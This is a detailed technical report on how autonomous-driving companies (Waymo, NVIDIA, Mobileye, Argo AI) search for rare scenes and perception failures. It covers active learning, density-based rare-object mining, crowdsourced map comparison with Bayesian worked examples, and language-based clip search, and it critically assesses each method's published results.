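The improvement is in the expected direction, but it is small, and Xu and colleagues give no margin of error. The score also measures driving rather than perception. A model that fails to detect a dog beside the road can still score 10 if the best path was straight ahead. Xu and colleagues chose this approach partly because it is impractical to label objects such as a flock of birds precisely. As a result, the dataset can't be used to directly calculate how many objects a model misses.

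Xu and colleagues say they drew on a very large database spanning millions of miles, but they don't give the size of the pool that produced the 4,021 segments, or say whether it included the logs from their trial. They identify the cities only by letter. Most of the data comes from three cities, and the others appear only in the test set, which is useful for testing a model in unfamiliar places. But outsiders can't tell whether Waymo searched all its cities equally thoroughly.

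The release also doesn't show what Waymo's own software detected in these scenes. The segments come from both autonomous and manual driving, and the published data doesn't include the automatic labels that the search rules used. So an outsider who notices a half-hidden pedestrian in a clip can't check whether the deployed system detected the person late, misclassified them or missed them.

The labelling method may favour scenes that the system handled. Xu and colleagues told raters to choose the key moment from the frames in which the autonomous vehicle had already begun to respond, for example by braking or changing lanes. If the software had missed a hazard completely, the raters would have had no response to mark.

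## Waymo and NVIDIA: published tests of automatic selection

Content Search needs a query, so an engineer has to think of scooter riders before the tool can find any. Active learning selects images without a query. Engineers train a network on labelled images, then run it on a large unlabelled collection. A program scores each unlabelled image by how much the network is likely to learn from it, and annotators label the highest-scoring images.

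NVIDIA, a chip company that also develops driving software, published a controlled test of this approach in 2020, and Waymo published one in 2022. Both papers are old for this field, but unlike Karpathy's talks, they describe the selection method in detail and compare it with other ways of choosing the same number of examples.

### Images that divide the detectors

Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, describe a system built around several object detectors. NVIDIA's team trained the detectors independently, so they tend to give different answers where the training data is thin. Each one estimates the probability *p* that, say, a bicycle is centred at a given position in the image. The system's main score, called mutual information, compares these estimates:

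*MI* = *H*(average *p*) − average *H*(*p*)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and has a maximum of 1 bit when *p* is 0.5. If two detectors both give a patch a 50% chance of being a bicycle, the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If one gives it 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but each detector's entropy is 0.47, so the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The subtraction is meant to screen out patches that look equally unclear to every detector. An image's score is the highest value at any position.

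The team first simulated the process on 847,000 images that people had already labelled. It trained detectors on a random 100,000, let the system choose 200,000 more, and tested the retrained detectors on 33,000 other images. It scored them from 0 to 100 on average precision, which rewards a detector for finding real objects without reporting false ones. Detectors retrained on images chosen by mutual information scored 75.30, compared with 73.36 for random selection. Plain entropy led to a score of 75.21, so the subtraction made almost no difference.

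The chosen images also took more work to label because they contained 4.77 million boxes, 29% more than the random ones. Some of the advantage may come from these extra boxes. A rule that added up the uncertainty of every detected box scored highest, at 75.71, but it tended to select crowded scenes, and its images contained 7.11 million boxes.

In a longer experiment, the team repeated the cycle three times. By then both training sets contained most of the collection, and the lead over random selection had shrunk to 0.3 points. Results were much better when the system could also pick images it had already used, so that difficult ones counted more than once in training. The detector trained this way scored 73.2 with only 402,000 different images, compared with 69.0 for one trained on the whole collection. For bicycles the gap was nearly ten points.

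### A contest with human experts

NVIDIA's more realistic test focused on people and bicycles at night, which were scarce in the original training set. The team used recording metadata to shortlist 2 million unlabelled night images, and eight detectors scored them. The system chose the top 19,000, alternating between high scores for people and for bicycles. Human experts hand-picked the 19,000 night images they considered most helpful. The two sets took about the same time to label.

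The team trained one detector on the original images plus those the experts chose, and another on the original images plus those the system chose. For testing, it held back a tenth of each new set, or about 1,900 images, and repeated the experiment with three different splits. The table shows the gains in average precision over a detector trained without the new images.

| | Experts' choices, combined test | System's choices, combined test | Experts' choices, experts' test images only | System's choices, experts' test images only |
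|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | +1.36% | +5.94% | +2.28% | +3.18% |
| People | +0.74% | +3.28% | +1.28% | +1.35% |
| Cars | +0.62% | +1.07% | +0.58% | +0.28% |

Haussmann and colleagues conclude that automatic selection improved the detector up to four times as much as manual selection did. That ratio comes from the combined test, in which the system had chosen about half of the images. A detector trained on the system's other choices has an advantage on this test because the test resembles its training set.

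The experts' own test images should favour the experts. The system's choices still did better on them for bicycles and about equally well for people, so the system was at least as good as the experts at the task it was given. But the fourfold figure probably exaggerates its lead. A random sample of night images would have favoured neither side, and Haussmann and colleagues report no such test.

The experts' results may also have suffered because they tended to pick runs of images from the same video, which contain many near-copies. Experts who took only one or two images from each video might have done better.

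All the new detectors performed about as well as the old one on the original 33,000 test images. An engineer who looked only at that test would have concluded that adding the 19,000 new images had not helped. Karpathy's team avoided this problem by testing hidden stop signs separately.

### Rare members of a common class

Waymo's paper concerns the variety within broad categories that Anguelov, one of its authors, described. Examples are a flatbed trailer labelled as a vehicle and a person in a Halloween costume labelled as a pedestrian. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, call such objects the intra-class long tail. Their method estimates how rare each object is without anyone having to name it:

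1. A detector trained on labelled lidar data finds objects in unlabelled recordings.
2. For each object, a program takes the features that the detector computed inside the object's box and turns them into an embedding.
3. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, reduces the embedding to ten numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible.
4. A flow model, described below, estimates how densely objects occur around that point in the ten-dimensional space.
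5. The program converts the density into a rareness score.

The score for an object with embedding **x** is

*r* = −log *p*(**x**)

where *p*(**x**) is the estimated density. An object with many similar neighbours has a high density and a low score.

To estimate the density, a flow model learns a reversible function that maps the embeddings onto a standard bell curve, whose density is easy to calculate. If the function maps **x** to **z**, then

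log *p*(**x**) = log *p*(**z**) + log |det(d**z**/d**x**)|

The last term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around **x**.

Suppose the embedding were just the vehicle's length, and lengths followed a bell curve centred on 4.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The function would be *z* = (*x* − 4.5)/0.5, which doubles distances. A 4.5-metre car has *z* = 0, a density of 0.40 × 2 = 0.80 and a rareness score of 0.2. A 6.5-metre van has *z* = 4 and a score of 8.2. Waymo's model works in ten dimensions and its function can be nonlinear, so it can also represent several separate clusters of common vehicles.

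Earlier researchers had trained flow models directly on images and found that the models sometimes gave unfamiliar images higher probabilities than familiar ones. Such models respond mainly to local patterns of pixels. Waymo seems to avoid this problem by using detector features instead. Its flow model gave pedestrians much lower probabilities than vehicles. It also gave lower probabilities to vehicles from the Kirkland set, which comes from a different area and is mostly rainy.

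The rarest objects in Waymo's public dataset included flatbed trailers, a truck's loading ramp and a motorcycle underneath a trailer. Some of the others were labelling mistakes, because a wrongly drawn box also produces an unusual embedding. A search for rare objects therefore also helps check the labels.

The selection method that Jiang and colleagues call "cost-aware" accounts for cost through a budget of *K* tracks, not through a term in the score. A track is one object followed through a recording. An annotator starts with the highest-scoring object and labels its whole track. The program then deletes all other detections of that object and moves on to the next, until the annotator has labelled *K* tracks. A strange lorry that appears in 200 frames therefore uses one unit of the budget instead of 200. The method counts every track equally, although some surely take longer to label.

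### Rare or merely hard

Jiang and colleagues argue that engineers should look for rare objects instead of hard ones. A detector does badly on a rare object because it was trained on too few like it, and more labels can fix that. More labels won't help with a hard object, such as one of Anguelov's distant parked cars, because the sensor data lack the necessary information.

Disagreement between detectors exposes both kinds of object. To separate them, the team also tested a second score:

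*r* = *h* × *v*

Here *v* is the variance of five detectors' confidence in the object, with a missed detection counted as zero. The filter *h* is 1 if the object has more than 200 lidar points and is less than 50 metres away, and 0 otherwise.

For the main experiment, the team used 10% of the recordings in Waymo's training set as starting data and hid the labels on the rest. Each selection rule then chose 1,268 tracks for human labelling, about 3% of the remaining tracks. The starting detector labelled everything else. Because no list of all rare vehicles exists, the team used vehicles longer than 7 metres as a stand-in. The last two columns show average precision, here on a scale of 0 to 1.

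| How the rule chose tracks | Large vehicles among the chosen tracks | All vehicles | Large vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.60% | 0.873 | 0.355 |
| Most disagreement between detectors | 13.72% | 0.869 | 0.353 |
| Largest predicted boxes | not reported | 0.865 | 0.498 |
| Disagreement with the filter | 24.61% | 0.886 | 0.478 |
| Lowest density | 30.60% | 0.882 | 0.483 |
| The detector's worst results, using the hidden labels | not reported | 0.865 | 0.341 |
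| True length over 7 metres, using the hidden labels | all | 0.869 | 0.583 |

Selection by disagreement alone found five times as many large vehicles as random selection, but the retrained detector was no better at detecting them. Adding the filter raised the score for large vehicles from 0.353 to 0.478. The two rules use the same measure of disagreement and differ only in the filter, so this is good evidence for the distinction between rare and hard examples.

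More surprisingly, selecting the detector's worst results did worse than random selection, both overall and on large vehicles. The rule had access to the correct answers, so it could pick the objects that the detector had missed or placed badly. A company that simply collects its failures and trains on them may have the same problem, since many of those failures may be impossible to fix with labels.

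One weakness is that the filter and the test both favour large vehicles. A lorry reflects more laser pulses than a hatchback at the same distance, so it is more likely to meet the filter's minimum of 200 points, and the detector then scores higher on the test for finding large vehicles. But the filter also improved the score for vehicles between 3 and 7 metres long, from 0.879 to 0.893, so it must have done more than pick out lorries.

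Choosing the largest predicted boxes needs no flow model and worked slightly better for large vehicles than either of Waymo's methods, but it did worse overall. A simple rule may be enough if engineers already know which kind of rare object they need, while density is more useful for finding kinds they haven't thought of.

### Where the 30.97% comes from

The paper's headline result is a 30.97% relative improvement in average precision on rare objects, here meaning vehicles longer than 7 metres. This corresponds to a rise of 13.5 points, from 43.59 to about 57.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The paper's main results table gives the starting figure as 41.9, which would make the improvement 36%.

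The comparison is also uneven, because only the improved detector learned from an extra 1,268 tracks labelled by people. Both detectors learned from the labelled 10% and from automatic labels that a stronger model, which uses several frames at once, produced for the other recordings. The 30.97% therefore combines the benefit of extra human labels with the benefit of choosing them well. The table above isolates the effect of selection, because every rule had the same budget and the same weaker automatic labels. Selecting by density instead of at random raised the score for large vehicles by 36%, from 0.355 to 0.483, which supports the paper's main claim.

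The overall gain was tiny because large vehicles are uncommon. With the stronger automatic labels, the extra human labels raised average precision for all vehicles from 0.902 to 0.904.

With a budget of 6% instead of 3%, the detector scored 0.612 on large vehicles, slightly above the 0.602 of a detector trained entirely on human labels. Jiang and colleagues conclude that training on 16% of the labels can match training on all of them. That holds for a lenient test, in which a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 50% of the volume they cover together. When their supplement reports results at a stricter 70%, the detector trained on 16% of the labels scored 0.415 on large vehicles, compared with 0.458 for full labelling. On the 5% of vehicles that the flow model ranked as rarest, it scored 0.126, compared with 0.178.

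The supplement also reports a test on pedestrians, in which 10% of the remaining tracks were selected for labelling. Waymo's method scored 0.060 on the rarest 5%, over 50% higher than the 0.038 for random selection, but the detector still performed very badly on these pedestrians. It scored only 0.111 with every track labelled, so better selection from this dataset could not have solved the problem.

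### What later tests found

Later industry papers mostly select data for variety or for measured benefit. In *SSE*, another NVIDIA paper, Shen, Chang and colleagues (2024) use large pretrained models to describe the content of each image. They then keep a subset with as much variety as possible and add new kinds of scene from unlabelled data. They report better performance without a larger training set.

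Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, estimate the benefit directly. The NVIDIA-led team divided a public collection of driving clips into groups, such as one for each city, and trained a model on small samples from each group to see how much it improved. It then fitted a curve to each group:

improvement from *n* clips = *a*(1 − e^(−*n*/*τ*))

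The most a group can contribute is *a*, and *τ* determines how quickly its benefit levels off. The method always takes the next clip from the group with the largest expected gain. Suppose city X has *a* = 6 and *τ* = 300, and city Y has *a* = 10 and *τ* = 2,000. The first clip from X adds 0.02 points and the first from Y adds 0.005, so the method starts with X and switches to Y after about 416 clips. In the real experiment, it selected clips from Boston and Singapore first and from Pittsburgh later.

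The model in this test was an end-to-end planner, so the score measures driving instead of perception. The planner started at 72.0 out of 100, and each method added 4,000 clips:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Fitted curves | 84.25 |
| Greatest variety | 83.63 |
| Random | 80.38 |
| Most uncertainty | 73.46 |

Selection based on the fitted curves needed only about 720 clips to match random selection with 4,000. Selecting for variety alone did almost as well, and it needs no trial runs. Selecting by uncertainty did much worse than random selection, which fits Waymo's argument but contrasts with NVIDIA's 2020 result. The 2020 test used a different kind of model and a collection of a different size, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible. In practice, a company has to test a selection rule again for each new model.

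Dimlioglu and colleagues also tried ignoring the groups and selecting the clips on which the planner scored worst. This beat random selection by a wide margin, whereas selecting the lidar detector's worst results had failed. The difference may arise because the clips usually contain enough information to drive well, so most of the planner's mistakes are fixable, unlike a lidar detector's mistakes on distant cars.

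*Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026) measures how much rarity and difficulty overlap for a model that navigates city streets. The researchers labelled about 5% of episodes as hard because the model's error was large. Of the rare episodes, 14.48% were hard, roughly three times the overall share, so rarity helps to predict failure. But about three-quarters of the hard episodes were not rare, so a company that searched only for rare scenes would miss most failures of this kind.

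None of these experiments measures search recall, because nobody knows how many rare scenes a large unlabelled collection contains. To solve this problem, a team led by Mercedes-Benz combined 423,798 images from eleven driving datasets and had people inspect every one (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026, *SearchAD*). Annotators spent over a minute on each image, more than 7,000 hours in all, and marked 90 rare kinds of object and scene, with separate categories for bicycles on the backs and on the roofs of cars.

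The best text search still missed most of the relevant images. If 100 images contained the requested thing, its top 100 results included about 18 of those images on average. Searching with example pictures did worse. Some errors came from related objects, such as ambulances in a search for medical staff, and others from misleading details, such as a dirty windscreen that resembled fog. Most of the objects are small in the frame, which makes the task harder than comparing cropped objects, as Waymo's Content Search does. Even so, the result gives good reason to doubt that a quick search finds most examples of anything rare.

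For *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving situations, an automatic evaluator screened more than 100,000 clips that engineers had already filtered. Experts accepted 81.72% of the clips it selected, whereas human reviewers kept only 30% of the miles that Xu and colleagues retrieved. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the engineers' filtering made the *nuReasoning* search easier. Neither figure shows how many good clips the search rejected.

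NVIDIA's engineers also still choose many scenes by naming the type they want. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which describes a model that generates video for driving simulation, reports that the team used a clip-search tool called SIL-Wheel to find rare weather, construction zones and vulnerable road users. The team used it to assemble both the training clips and the evaluation set, so scenes that the tool can't find may be missing from both, as with Tesla's hidden stop signs.

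### Beyond the fixed tests

NVIDIA's engineers started their night test from a weakness they already knew about. Waymo's method doesn't require a known weakness, and it can find combinations nobody requested, such as the motorcycle under the trailer. But it ranks objects by how unusual they are, so a person still has to check whether the software handled them correctly. Like Content Search, it also works only on objects that a detector has found. Looking for disagreement among the five detectors doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, such as confidently reporting a bicycle on a rack as a separate road user.

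The small dataset also limits what Waymo's experiment can show about finding rare scenes. The public dataset has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, which is about 6.4 hours of driving, or 160 miles at 25 miles per hour. A scene that occurs once in 100,000 miles would almost certainly not be in the dataset for any selection rule to find. Jiang and colleagues name the size of existing datasets as a limitation and say that results on a larger one would be more informative.

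Neither company reports how a car drove with a retrained detector. Better detection of lorries, as scored at 50% overlap, could prevent collisions, or it could have no effect because the older detector's boxes were already good enough for the planner. Finding out would require driving results for both detectors with the rest of the software unchanged.

Outsiders can try to repeat Waymo's experiment because its dataset is public, but not NVIDIA's comparison with the experts, because the 2 million night images and the original training set are internal. Computing time is an obstacle even with public data. *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a single detector on driving data can take up to 282 hours on a graphics processor. At that rate, the eight detectors that scored NVIDIA's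 night images would need about 2,250 hours of training before the system had chosen any images. The paper proposes comparing the objects in a candidate training set with those in the target data to estimate a selection method's value without training a detector each time.

Researchers at Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, have built an open-source version of the whole process. *Mcity Data Engine* (2025) describes how they used several models to search for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. The models immediately discarded the 56.54% of incoming data that showed none, and the team labelled 100 frames by hand. Other groups can run the same steps on their own recordings, though at a far smaller scale than NVIDIA's 19,000 images.

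## Mobileye: when cars and the shared map disagree

Comparing what a camera detects with a map can sometimes reveal an object that every detector missed, which none of the selection methods that Waymo and NVIDIA tested can do. Karpathy's team at Tesla used this kind of comparison to look for missed stop signs. Mobileye can do the same across a whole continent's roads because it builds its map from what the cameras in customers' cars detect.

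The company calls this system Road Experience Management (REM). According to Mobileye (2026), it covers more than 95% of public roads in the United States and Europe, and five of the world's ten largest carmakers contribute data. Their cars covered 34 billion miles in 2025, or about 150 million kilometres a day.

That is a lot of data, but much less than Mobileye once expected. *CES 2021*, Schultz's (2021) live blog of a talk by Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, gives the rate at the time as 8 million kilometres a day and the forecast for 2024 as 1 billion a day. Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033* puts the 2025 total slightly lower, at 32 billion miles, and says this was 20% more than in 2024. That makes the 2024 rate about 120 million kilometres a day, roughly an eighth of the forecast.

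### From many drives to one map

Software in the car detects lane markings, road edges, signs and poles, and works out where each one is. It also reconstructs the car's path from camera images and motion sensors. The car then sends coordinates and labels to Mobileye, normally without images.

A Mobileye patent application, *Crowdsourcing and Distributing a Sparse Map, and Lane Measurements* (2018), describes a map that stores a traffic sign in 38 bytes: 8 for its size, 12 for its position relative to the road and the previous landmark, 2 for its type and 16 for its GPS coordinates. Twenty such signs in a kilometre take up 760 bytes, well within REM's usual 10 kilobytes per kilometre. A billboard or shop sign has no standard type, so the map uses 50 bytes to store a condensed pattern of its colours and shapes.

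Much of what the cars record never reaches the server. According to Mobileye's *The Why and How of Making HD Maps for Automated Vehicles* (2019), a car first checks whether the company wants the data from a trip, which depends on how much it has recently collected from each road. For privacy, the car also discards everything within a large, random distance of the start and end of the trip. Mobileye therefore probably gets little data on signs in dead-end streets, because most trips that pass them begin or end nearby.

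*Active Image Sensing for a Navigational System* (Gdalyahu, 2021), another Mobileye patent application, describes how the server combines the drives. GPS alone is too imprecise, so the server looks for landmarks that appear in several drives. It takes one drive as the reference, shifts or stretches the others until their landmarks line up, and averages the positions. In one example, only one of seven drives contains a particular sign, so the server rejects the sign as a "ghost".

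Once the map exists, the server compares new drives with it. If a difference exceeds a set threshold, the server can request more data from that car and others, such as extra images or the positions of one type of landmark. The threshold can be stricter on a tight bend with several lanes than on a straight single-lane road. Data from the other cars helps show whether the difference is real or a false alarm.

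A patent application describes what a system could do, and Mobileye's servers may not do all of this. But Mobileye's *REM™ Gives Our Autonomous Vehicles the HD Maps They Need* (2021) confirms the central step, in which the company automatically compares uploaded data with the existing map and updates the map where it detects a change.

### Three explanations for a missing sign

Suppose the map shows a stop sign at a junction, but a passing car reports none. Workers may have removed the sign. The map may be wrong, perhaps because cars misidentified an advertisement as a stop sign on several early drives. Or the sign may still be there, and the car's perception system failed to detect it.

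One drive cannot distinguish these explanations, but a series of drives often can:

| Which drives report the mapped sign | Likeliest explanation | What else could produce this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all of them up to a certain date, then none | The road changed | New leaves, or a software update that made detection worse |
| A few of the earliest, then none | The map was wrong | Workers removed the sign soon after the first drives |
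| All except one | Perception failed once, perhaps because a lorry was in the way | Someone covered the sign for a day |
| About four in ten throughout | The sign exists but is hard to detect | The sign is there only part of the time, like one on a gate |

The last pattern is the most useful for finding perception failures. Engineers could sort the misses by time of day, lane and car model, which could reveal a triggering condition that nobody had listed in advance. If nearly all the misses happened at sunset, low sun would be the likely cause, and if they happened only in the right-hand lane, the cause might be a tree.

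Mobileye's patents focus more on whether a condition will last. In *Adaptive road model manager*, the server receives reports from cars that had to adjust a planned manoeuvre, and updates the map only if the cause was not transient. *Self-aware system for adaptive navigation* (Shashua, Gdalyahu and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar test to camera images that conflict with the map. These tests should stop a parked lorry from altering the map, but leaves that hide a sign for months may look like a permanent change.

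*Systems and methods for updating navigational maps*, a patent for autonomous vehicles, describes a car that compares two of its sensors before remapping a place, to check whether poor calibration explains the mismatch. This could expose a fault in one car, but it would not help with the leaves, which hide the sign even from a perfectly calibrated camera.

### Three drives without a report

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the evidence from repeated drives can seem. Suppose three cars in a row pass the mapped stop sign without reporting it. Assume each car has a 2% chance of missing a sign that is there, the misses are independent, and the chance that workers had removed the sign was 0.1% before these drives.

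If the sign has gone, all three cars will certainly fail to report it. If it is still there, the chance of three misses is 0.02³, or eight in a million. Bayes' rule gives the probability of removal:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02³) ≈ 0.992

The server could therefore be about 99% sure that the sign has gone. Now add a 0.001 chance that leaves hide the sign from every car:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.001 + 0.998 × 0.02³) ≈ 0.498

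The probability of removal falls to about 50%, and more drives of the same kind cannot raise it any further:

| Drives in a row without a report | Probability of removal, ignoring leaves | Probability of removal, allowing for leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 71% | 42% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 49.8% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 50.0% |

Extra drives rule out the possibility that cars missed the sign by chance, but they don't show whether it was removed or is hidden by leaves, because no car would report it in either case. A server that deleted signs after three drives without a report, and didn't account for leaves, would be wrong about half the time. Deleting the sign would also make the error harder to find, since the map would then match the cars' reports.

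To break the tie, the server needs observations that would differ depending on whether the sign was removed or is hidden by leaves, such as those from a van whose higher camera might see over the branch. If leaves hide the sign from only half of such vans, a single van reporting the sign makes removal very unlikely, while a single van passing without reporting it raises the probability of removal to about two-thirds.

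Drivers' behaviour is another source of evidence, and it doesn't depend on the camera recognising the sign. Schultz lists stopping points among the features in REM's map, and reports that Mobileye infers some driving rules from how drivers behave. Suppose that nine in ten drivers stop at the overgrown sign, but only three in ten would still stop if it had been removed. If the chance that the sign is still there starts at 50%, one car stopping raises it to 75%. Stopping behaviour could even reveal a sign that was overgrown before the first cars mapped the road.

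The server also needs a count of the cars that did report the sign. Gdalyahu describes an option in which cars on well-mapped roads send only their differences from the map. This reduces the data they send, but three reports of a missing sign could then be out of three drives or 150. At a 2% miss rate, 150 drives past a clearly visible sign would produce three misses on average.

### What a whole fleet can miss

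Multiplying 2% by itself three times is valid only if the cars miss signs for unrelated reasons. Mobileye uses the same kind of multiplication to argue for two separate sensor systems in its self-driving cars, one with only cameras and the other with lidar and radar. If each system independently missed one critical object in a thousand, both would miss only one in a million. The company separates the systems by sensor type to make their errors more independent.

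REM's cars lack most of that independence. They all rely on a front camera and Mobileye's software, so glare or an unfamiliar sign design can make thousands of them fail in the same way. If many of them miss an object, that is good evidence that the miss was not a fluke, but much weaker evidence that the object isn't there.

Cars in the fleet vary somewhat, because carmakers mount cameras at different heights and the cars carry different generations of Mobileye's chips. Engineers could use these differences to compare two software versions on the same signs in the same week. If the older version reported 980 of 1,000 signs and the newer one only 930, roadworks would not explain the difference, since cars running each version passed the same signs. The comparison would reveal a weakness in the newer version but miss any weakness that both versions share.

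The rule for rejecting ghosts could also hide failures. *Crowdsourcing and Distributing a Sparse Map* describes accepting a landmark when the ratio of images that show it to images that don't exceeds a threshold, but doesn't specify the threshold. If the threshold were 1, the server would reject a real sign that the software detects in only 30% of images, because the ratio would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. The map would then lack the sign, so it would match the cars that miss the sign and make correct detections look like errors.

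### What Mobileye has documented

Most of Mobileye's public examples concern changes to the road. Its 2021 account of REM describes cars reporting new orange warning signs and traffic moving out of closed lanes, so that later cars can expect a construction zone. Schultz reported in January 2021 that the company updated its maps monthly and was aiming for "a matter of minutes". Mobileye now says updates can happen in near-real time.

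Mobileye's *Cloud-Enhanced Driver-Assist* also mentions construction zones, toll gates and the actual speed of traffic. Mobileye says its maps support intelligent speed assist, which helps drivers keep to the speed limit. Self Driving Cars 360's chapter list for a Mobileye video includes a speed-assist map among the REM products.

*How location reasoning helps AI agents make reliable real-world decisions*, from the rival map company HERE, gives a more specific example. Several cars detected a discrepancy at a road sign. The discrepancy again reflected a real change to the road, because a construction crew had added a second sign to divert lorries. HERE updated and distributed its map in under 24 hours.

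There appears to be no public account of Mobileye finding a specific perception error through a disagreement with its map. The company may well use REM this way, since the comparison already runs and would provide leads with little extra work, but this is an inference from how the system works. Mobileye says it creates, updates and validates the map without human intervention, so a disagreement can change the map without anyone at the company learning that a camera had failed.

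Some of Mobileye's examples involve things a camera cannot see. *Our REM™ HD Mapping Technology Isn’t Just for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a car that stays in its lane although snow covers the markings, because other cars recorded them earlier. The company's 2019 explanation of its maps gives the example of a parked truck that blocks a sign. In both cases the map makes the car safer but also makes the camera's failure harder to notice. The car drives correctly, so the driver has no reason to take over, and the mismatch between the camera and the map may be the only sign of the failure.

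Mobileye might not count these cases as errors. When it sets reliability targets for self-driving cars, it defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash. Missing a stop sign that is on the map would not qualify, although the same miss could matter a great deal on a road where the map is out of date.

### What a summary leaves out

REM's data can show that cars keep missing a sign at a particular junction, but not that leaves are covering it. Engineers also cannot train a detector on just a sign's type and coordinates. They need pictures, which Mobileye avoids sending because of the privacy risk and the amount of data.

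With Gdalyahu's supplementary requests, the server could get round this by asking the next few cars to send images from the junction. This should work for an overgrown sign, which will still be overgrown tomorrow, but not for a sign that a lorry hid for ten seconds, because the lorry will be gone when the next cars take their pictures.

A road map contains only things that stay in place. It has no entry for a bicycle on the back of a car, so Mobileye cannot use REM to detect that the software has counted the bicycle as a separate road user. To find failures like that, Mobileye has to rely on other sources, such as its archive of video clips.

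Mobileye gives up pictures in return for repeated observations of the same places. A Tesla clip shows one car's view of a sign, while REM may have data from hundreds of drives past the same one. At 20 landmarks per kilometre, the fleet's 2025 mileage would include about a trillion chances to detect one, and a 2% miss rate would produce some 22 billion misses. No team could review them all, but a program could rank the places where cars miss a landmark unusually often.

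### Argo AI's test with real map changes

Mobileye has published no error rates for its comparisons. The best evidence that outsiders can check comes from Argo AI, a self-driving company that closed in 2022. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) released recordings from 1,000 drives, each 30 to 90 seconds long, in six US cities. The recordings include more than 7.9 million images and the map each car was using. In 200 of the drives, the road no longer matches the map, and three separate panels of reviewers checked these changes.

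The dataset covers lane markings and crosswalks but not signs, which Lambert and Hays thought belonged with object detection. Real changes were so scarce that they kept all of them for the final test. They trained their models on accurate maps that they had altered, for example by deleting a crosswalk or changing the colour of a line. The models had to classify whether the map matched the road, and random guessing would score 50%.

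| What the model used | Score on artificial changes | Score on real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera view and map (best model) | 83.8% | 73.4% |
| View from above and map | 91.3% | 67.3% |
| Map alone | 84.4% | 54.3% |

The last row helps to explain why the scores fell. A model with no view of the road could identify most of the artificial changes, so the altered maps must have contained giveaways, such as a lopsided crosswalk. Real changes have no such flaws, and the same model did little better than guessing on them. A company that tested its map comparison only on artificial changes could badly overestimate how well it works.

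Lambert and Hays acknowledge that even 73.4% is far from good enough for a fleet. The best model correctly classified 72% of the views with a real change and 74% of those without one. They estimate that only about one in 18,000 of the 30-metre squares of city map that a car encounters has changed. If the model were as accurate on these squares as on the views, it would raise about 4,700 false alarms for every real change the car passed.

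Requiring three independent drives to agree would cut the false alarms to about 320, but it would catch only 37% of the real changes. If all three cars ran the same model, they would probably make many of the same mistakes, so more false alarms would remain.

Lambert and Hays also found that, over five months, lanes or crosswalks changed in 0.68% of regularly visited squares in Pittsburgh and 0.07% in Palo Alto. If stop signs disappeared at those rates, and the chance of leaves hiding a sign stayed at 0.1%, then after three drives without a report there would be an 87% chance that the sign had been removed in Pittsburgh, but only a 41% chance in Palo Alto. The same rule for deleting signs would therefore be much riskier in Palo Alto.

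Bateman (2024), in *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior Informed HD Map*, notes that meaningful map changes are relatively rare even for large commercial fleets. Bateman describes MapEX, a method that avoids this shortage by training a model to repair artificially altered maps. Such examples can be made in almost unlimited numbers, but Argo AI's results show why testing still requires real ones.

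## Mobileye: searching for failures by description

Mobileye uses an archive of video to find failures that its map cannot reveal. *Mobileye's Self-Driving Secret?*, a January announcement (Mobileye, 2022), puts the archive at 200 petabytes, or 16 million one-minute clips (about 267,000 hours) from 25 years of driving. More than 2,500 annotators and automatic software label the footage, and the company processes 100 petabytes a month on up to 500,000 processor cores.

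Mobileye's engineers search the archive in ordinary language, with queries such as "tractor covered in snow" and "traffic light in low sun". Mobileye says a query can return thousands of results within seconds. An engineer who suspects that low sun causes missed traffic lights can search for those scenes by describing them, whereas Waymo's similarity search has to start from a picture.

Mobileye did not report search precision or recall for any query, or name any perception failure that the search helped find.

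### How a sentence finds a clip

The simplest way to search by description is to match the words against labels, which works only if somebody chose "tractor" and "snow" as labels. Another way is to give text and images a shared embedding space. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, has one network that embeds images and another that embeds sentences. Training adjusts both networks so that each image's embedding is similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of the other captions in the batch. Afterwards, the embedding of "tractor covered in snow" is close to those of pictures of snowy tractors, even if nobody has labelled them. Mobileye did not explain in 2022 which method it used.

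A shared embedding space matches objects well but events poorly. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) tested this with 10,000 descriptions of scenes in 1,000 short driving logs, such as a vehicle turning left across the car's path in the rain. One method compared each description with CLIP's embeddings of every tracked object. Another used a language model to translate the description into a small program made of ready-made functions, such as "turning" and "changing lanes", then ran it on the objects' tracks.

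The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of matching logs that a method accepts and the share of non-matching logs that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%.

| Search method | Tracks from perception software | Tracks from human labels |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 51.1% | 54.7% |
| Program written by a language model | 71.8% | 81.1% |

CLIP did little better than guessing because a picture of a single object leaves out its movement and most of its surroundings. The programs did much better, but their score fell nine points when they relied on perception software, whose misses also make the search worse.

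*SMc2f* (2026) describes a rapid shift from hand-written rules to plain-language search, and the results have improved. In *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added functions that query a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. One function checks whether something hides an object, and another checks whether an object has anything attached to it, as a search for bicycles on cars requires. They also ran each program on real logs and gave the language model a summary of the results so that it could correct mistakes such as confusing front with back or setting a threshold too strictly. These and other changes raised balanced accuracy on their validation data from 68.0% to 79.8%. The best entry in that year's contest scored 80.75% on the test data.

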